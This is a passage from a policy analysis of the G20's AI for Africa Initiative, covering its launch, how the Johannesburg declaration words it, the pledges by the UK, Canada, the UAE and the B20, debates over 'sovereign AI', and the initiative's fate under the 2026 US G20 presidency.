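The group published its final Rio report on 18 November 2025, four days before the Johannesburg summit opened. On the same timetable, final scores for Johannesburg would be due around the Miami summit in December 2026. If the group again selects only about a dozen commitments, it may leave the AI commitment unscored a second time.

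## The AI for Africa Initiative, its funding and what has followed

The leaders welcome the AI for Africa Initiative in paragraph 47 of the Johannesburg declaration, the only one of the four AI paragraphs in which they mention financial resources. Neither the G20 nor the African Union appears to have published a founding document, budget or work plan for the initiative, and it has no known secretariat.

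### How the initiative began

The 55-member African Union developed the initiative with South Africa's presidency. Planning was under way by April 2025, when UN Development Programme officials Opp and Massally (2025) wrote in *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure* that the Union and the presidency were working together on "the necessary coalitions and plans". Opp and Massally called it the "AI in Africa Initiative", a name The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025) still used five days before the launch.

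The launch took place at the AI for Africa Conference, which South Africa hosted in Cape Town with UNESCO's support. The conference opened on 30 September, the day the task force's ministers met. Haddadi spoke as deputy chairperson of the African Union Commission, the Union's executive, and closed *Keynote Statement* by asking for "the expected support to AI4Africa initiative", but did not mention a sum or say who would run the initiative.

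The initiative is meant to attract the resources needed to carry out the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which the Union adopted in 2024. According to a 2025 African Union press release, the Union's aims are to make AI available for development, build home-grown capacity, involve many sectors in governance, and write rules that encourage adoption while protecting people.

Those means are the four "building blocks" that appear in both G20 texts: computing power, talent and training, datasets, and infrastructure. A team building a speech recognition system for isiZulu needs all four: time on specialised chips, engineers, recordings, and a data centre with reliable electricity. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, according to The Conversation, and Opp and Massally estimate that only 5 per cent of African AI talent has adequate computing power. Elsewhere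 in their declaration, the G20 leaders wrote that more than 600 million Africans have no electricity.

The blocks also differ greatly in cost. Small grants can pay for datasets. The Lacuna Fund, which funds open data for machine learning, has helped African researchers build more than 75. Computing power costs far more. The Conversation reports that Europe has pooled over 8 billion dollars for its shared supercomputers.

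In its statement at the conference, the South Centre (2025) praised the initiative's "emphasis on coherence across legal, ethical, and technical domains", which neither G20 text mentions, so an outline of the initiative probably circulated there. WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* (2025) describes a platform that participants can join to share computing power and datasets. The initiative might plausibly work this way, but there seems to be no public procedure for joining and no office that handles offers.

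### What the leaders agreed to in paragraph 47

Most of paragraph 47 comes from the task force's Cape Town statement, with a few changes.

| Passage | Cape Town statement | Johannesburg declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The initiative itself | "acknowledged" | "welcome the launch" |
| Who developed it | The African Union, with South Africa's presidency | Not stated |
| Access to computing power and the other building blocks | "We will promote" | "We encourage the promotion of" |
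| Voluntary contributions and sovereign AI capabilities | "We encourage" | "We encourage" |

The leaders spoke more warmly of the initiative than the task force had, but committed themselves to less. The task force's text said "We will promote access to computing power", a promise that would let a reader ask a government a year later what it had done. The Johannesburg wording only requires a government to encourage others to promote access. The change matters less than it seems, however, because the promise appeared only in a chair's statement, while 19 members backed the softer version.

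In paragraph 47, the leaders did not name a responsible body, a sum or a date for the AI for Africa Initiative, though they gave such details for other African projects in the declaration. In paragraph 28 they welcomed Mission 300, a platform led by the World Bank Group and the African Development Bank that aims to connect 300 million people to electricity by 2030. In paragraph 49 they commended South Africa for strengthening the Compact with Africa, a G20 scheme to attract private investment. The Compact's second phase runs from 2025 to 2033 and has a multi-donor World Bank fund. The drafters could therefore have been specific about the AI initiative if it had had a host or a budget.

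They also left out the task force's references to women's empowerment and to the African Continental Free Trade Area, which the task force had said could help AI businesses grow across borders.

### What "sovereign" could mean

Both texts call for "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" without defining the phrase. On the strictest reading, Africans would own the data centres, train the models and make the chips. Very few countries are close to this, and none of them is in Africa. Even the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which plans one of the world's largest data centre hubs, will run it on US technology, according to The New Arab's *UAE announces $1 billion initiative to expand AI in Africa* (2025).

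Haddadi's keynote offers a more practical reading, in which sovereignty means entering partnerships from a position of strength and does "not mean isolation". Haddadi wanted Africa to invest in computing power and connectivity, protect its data as a strategic asset, and turn knowledge into African-owned intellectual property. On this view, foreign chips and capital are acceptable as long as Africans can set enough of the terms.

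Cassava Technologies, which runs data centres and networks in Africa, has a partnership with the US chip maker Nvidia. Opp and Massally welcomed it as a step towards African AI infrastructure. A data centre on African soil comes under local law, so a government could protect the health records in it or require the operator to reserve computing time for universities. The operator would still depend on Nvidia for new chips, and the US government can restrict their export. If foreign lenders paid for the building, some of the income would leave the continent. The sovereignty of such a project depends mostly on its contracts, which determine who can cut off access, who may use the data, and who owns the models trained on it.

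It also matters whose sovereignty the leaders meant. Few African countries can afford large AI data centres of their own, and IT-Online reports that African ministers at a forum in Cape Town backed shared regional hubs. This makes economic sense, but a Malawian university that used a hub in Johannesburg would depend on a South African provider instead of an American one. The word "Africa-centric" is even less precise, and could describe a model that a foreign company trains abroad to work well in African languages.

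The leaders added that partnerships should focus on "investment models that generate sustainable value on the continent". This would favour a project that trains local engineers over one that only sells a service. But the leaders did not say how much of the value should stay in Africa, so almost any investor could claim to meet the condition.

### Who pledged what

Governments and investors announced about 1.1 billion dollars for AI and digital projects around the time of the Cape Town meetings and the summit. The pledges came from the United Kingdom, Canada, the UAE and the B20, the G20's business forum. Less than 0.5 per cent of the money has a stated link to the initiative.

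| Pledge | Who pays | Link to the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, £2.75 million | UK (£1 million), Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the charity Community Jameel | UK government calls its projects a response to it |
| African hub on AI safety, sum not given | UK and IDRC | UK government says the launch "aligns with" it |
| AI for Development, $1 billion | UAE | None stated |
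| Digital Inclusion Fund, $100 million | Investors whom the B20 still had to find | None stated |

The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*, published on 1 October 2025, presents the projects as "responding to" the initiative. The UK pays £1 million of the alliance's £2.75 million budget. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* puts the total at more than 5 million Canadian dollars, about the same amount at the time. IDRC counts Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a co-funder of this total, but the UK government places Google.org in a wider collaboration worth 7.5 million dollars.

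The alliance pays for experiments that test whether AI tools improve people's lives. It could, for instance, compare pupils who use an AI tutor with similar pupils who do not. Such experiments are useful to a ministry deciding what to buy, but they do not provide computing power, and some will take place in Asia.

The University of Cape Town hosts the safety hub and leads it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. The hub's staff plan to develop tools that detect AI risks in several African languages, train students and officials, and represent African priorities in international debates on AI safety. The hub is the twelfth lab in AI for Development (AI4D), an existing British and Canadian programme at African public universities. IDRC describes both projects as an expansion of AI4D and does not mention the AI for Africa Initiative. The hub opened on 28 September,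 according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, two days before the initiative's launch. The donors would therefore probably have funded the hub without the initiative.

The UAE's pledge of one billion dollars is by far the largest. A UAE minister announced it at the Johannesburg summit, which the country attended as South Africa's guest. The money is for AI infrastructure and services in fields such as education, health care and climate adaptation. The UAE said it would "invest" the money, which could mean commercial stakes or loans as well as grants. By its own count, the UAE invested more than 118 billion dollars in Africa from 2020 to 2024.

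The B20's fund is for start-ups in fields such as internet access, online education and farming technology, not specifically AI. It would combine commercial money with cheaper capital from public or charitable sources, so that private investors carry less of the risk. Its organisers announced it at a business breakfast, and in late November 2025 they were still deciding how to govern it and looking for the first large investors. The 100 million dollars was therefore a target, which the leaders had not endorsed.

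Several other funds have similar names and goals but are not part of the G20 platform. The South Centre mentioned an "AI for Africa Fund" that was still being explored. ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* covers a plan from a summit in Kigali. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which aims to raise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to Fintech News.

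Germany's development ministry (BMZ) also attended the Cape Town conference. In its *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (2025), the ministry expressed "strong interest" in the commitments of G20 members but made none of its own.

All the sums above are pledges or targets. The donors' announcements do not record any payments, and there is no public total of what they have spent since.

### The African Union and the US presidency in 2026

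The African Union says it declared AI a strategic priority at a policy dialogue in 2025 and planned another dialogue for its February 2026 summit. It has given the AI for Africa Initiative little prominence in its G20 work. In April 2026, officials met in Equatorial Guinea to review South Africa's G20 presidency and prepare for the American one. The African Union's *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa’s 2026 G20 Priorities* (2026) mentions digital transformation but not the initiative, and AI is not among the six priorities it lists for the Union's G20 membership.

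The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and cut the group's programme sharply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted 22 working groups and three task forces under South Africa. Secretary of State Marco Rubio planned four working groups and three themes: less regulation, secure and affordable energy, and new technologies such as AI (quoted in Global Summitry Project, *Something of a Contradiction*). AI thus moved up the agenda, but the new structure did not include South Africa's AI task force.

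Innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 for the year's main AI meeting. Just beforehand, a White House official said the United States would urge members not to create new bodies to govern AI, while Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were to attend in person.

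The ministers issued a joint statement and a separate text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), in which they asked governments at all levels to adopt policies that "intentionally promote innovation". U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the joint statement's six themes: pro-innovation policy, technology for prosperity, skills, intellectual property, technical standards, and investment in industry and supply chains. None of the six is about Africa or giving poorer countries access to computing power. There is still some continuity with Cape Town, because in their statement the ministers supported AI in public services, digital skills and "risk-based approaches", all of which South Africa's task force had favoured.

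Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the result "a historic moment of unity", and IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) likewise reported a consensus of the Group of 20. Washington had not invited South Africa to its 2026 G20 year, whereas the United States had disputed the Johannesburg consensus after choosing to stay away.

That exclusion extends to the leaders' summit in Miami, due on 14 and 15 December 2026. The guest list omits South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026) attributes the ban partly to the allegations behind Trump's 2025 boycott and partly to accusations that South Africa supports Hamas and is close to Iran. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz asked Washington to relent. South Africa's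 ambassador, Roelf Meyer, said in October that his country had moved on, would attend the B20 meeting in Washington, and was already talking to the United Kingdom, which chairs the G20 in 2027 (Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026)).

The United States has also excluded the heads of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank from the summit and invited only the leaders of sovereign states, according to 凤凰网's *所有国际组织都被拒之门外，特朗普为何把G20开成“闭门会”？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why Trump has turned the summit into a closed-door meeting. The commentary does not mention the African Union, which is a full G20 member but not a state. If the rule also applied to the Union, neither of the initiative's two founders would attend.

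### Is a voluntary platform enough?

A voluntary platform has advantages for a group that cannot bind its members. Compulsory contributions would have needed the consent of governments that were already resisting much weaker language. Voluntary contributions let a willing country start at once, and a non-member such as the UAE could take part. The African Union can keep its own strategy instead of accepting one from donors. A hostile presidency also cannot easily shut the platform down, since members do not need Washington's permission to pay for a data centre in Kenya.

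The Compact with Africa is some evidence that a voluntary initiative can work. It has lasted since 2017 and recently gained Zambia and Angola. But unlike the AI initiative, it has a membership and the World Bank's support.

The objection to the platform is that donors who choose freely tend to fund work they were already doing. The British and Canadian projects fit this pattern. They also cover research and training, the cheaper building blocks. African officials ask most insistently for computing power, which has attracted no pledge under the initiative. People interviewed for TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* (2025) said that start-ups need money, computing power and customers, and that African governments must support the declaration with money from their own budgets.

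So far the record supports the critics. The lack of anyone to collect and count contributions is a bigger problem than the fact that they are voluntary. If Canada offered computing time, for example, it is unclear which office would accept it or decide which universities should get it. A small team at the African Union Commission could do this and publish a list of offers and requests, at little cost and without a new G20 agreement. The UK has more reason than most members to support this during its presidency in 2027, because it has already tied some of its own money to the initiative.
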